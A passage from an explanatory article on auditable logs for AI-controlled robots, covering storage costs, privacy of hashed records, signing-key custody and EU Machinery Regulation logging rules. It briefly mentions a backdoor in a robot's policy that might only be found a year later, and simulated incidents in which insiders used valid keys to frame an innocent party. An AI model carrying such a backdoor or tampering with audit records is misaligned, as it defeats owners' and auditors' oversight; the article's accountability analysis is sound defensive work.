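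ARI ran on a real drone but attests ordinary control code, not the output of a large model. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to connect their system to a robot or a simulator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps a tamper-evident record of software agents' activity, including what an agent retrieved and which person approved a step. It records software actions, such as writing a file or changing a database, so it doesn't have to show that a robot arm followed a command.

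The largest technical gap is that nobody has yet tested a proof of computation for VLA models, so the owner would have to rely on a rerun. An ambitious robot maker could build most of the remaining links from existing parts.

### Storage, privacy and keys

At one kilobyte a second, the records take up about 29 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. If the policy uses three uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel images a second, these take up about 13 gigabytes per shift. Continuous video at the 100 megabits a second mentioned earlier would take up 360 gigabytes. A log like ARI's would add about 3 gigabytes and, based on the drone figures, take more than an hour to check.

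The owner could keep the hashes for years and delete the images after a month if nothing has happened. The chain would stay intact, but if someone discovered a backdoor in the policy a year later, the owner could no longer rerun old movements to see whether the backdoor had ever been active.

These images also show people at work or, for a home robot, a family's rooms, so outsiders should receive only hashes. Hashing hides a picture well but not a short instruction, because anyone can hash a likely phrase such as "put the blue box on shelf 4" and check whether the hashes match. The robot can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it. Even then, the times in the log could reveal how fast each worker loads a shelf, so the owner should limit who can read the log.

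Trade secrets create a similar problem, because rerunning the planner requires its host's prompt and weights. Before any accident happens, the parties should choose an auditor the host will accept, since the host will have less reason to cooperate afterwards.

If the robot's maker holds all the signing keys, the owner has little reason to trust the log in a dispute with the maker, and the maker would have the same objection if the owner held them. Each party should instead sign its own part. The host signs subtasks, a key inside the robot's hardware signs the records, and operators sign when they take over. Dishonest insiders can still misuse their keys. In each of Du and Chen's 600 simulated incidents, attackers used valid keys to make an innocent party a real cause of the harm, although the audit never found that party at fault.

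The warehouse owner and a workers' representative could each hold half of the key that unlocks the images, so that neither could look through the recordings without the other. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that divides identity information in a similar way. One government agency knows who a person is, another knows which AI agent belongs to which pseudonym, and neither can identify an agent's owner alone. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can still identify the owner.

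### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation will make some of this logging compulsory. Its main duties apply from 20 January 2027 (as corrected in July 2023). A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to obtain. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration.

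The manufacturer must enable a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and each entry must remain available for five years. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", works with some autonomy and uses software to perform its safety functions, it must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year.

These rules would cover much less than the warehouse record. The one-year rule covers only safety software, such as the program that stopped the arm after action 30, not the policy that chose the movement. It is also debatable whether a policy with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. The regulation requires protection against corruption but doesn't prescribe signatures or hash chains. The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events, but Du and Chen argue that such records need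 signatures and seals before anyone can rely on them in a dispute.

The Machinery Regulation's two retention rules exist only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority that its machine complies. They give the warehouse owner no right to see the logs, so the owner would have to secure access in the purchase contract.
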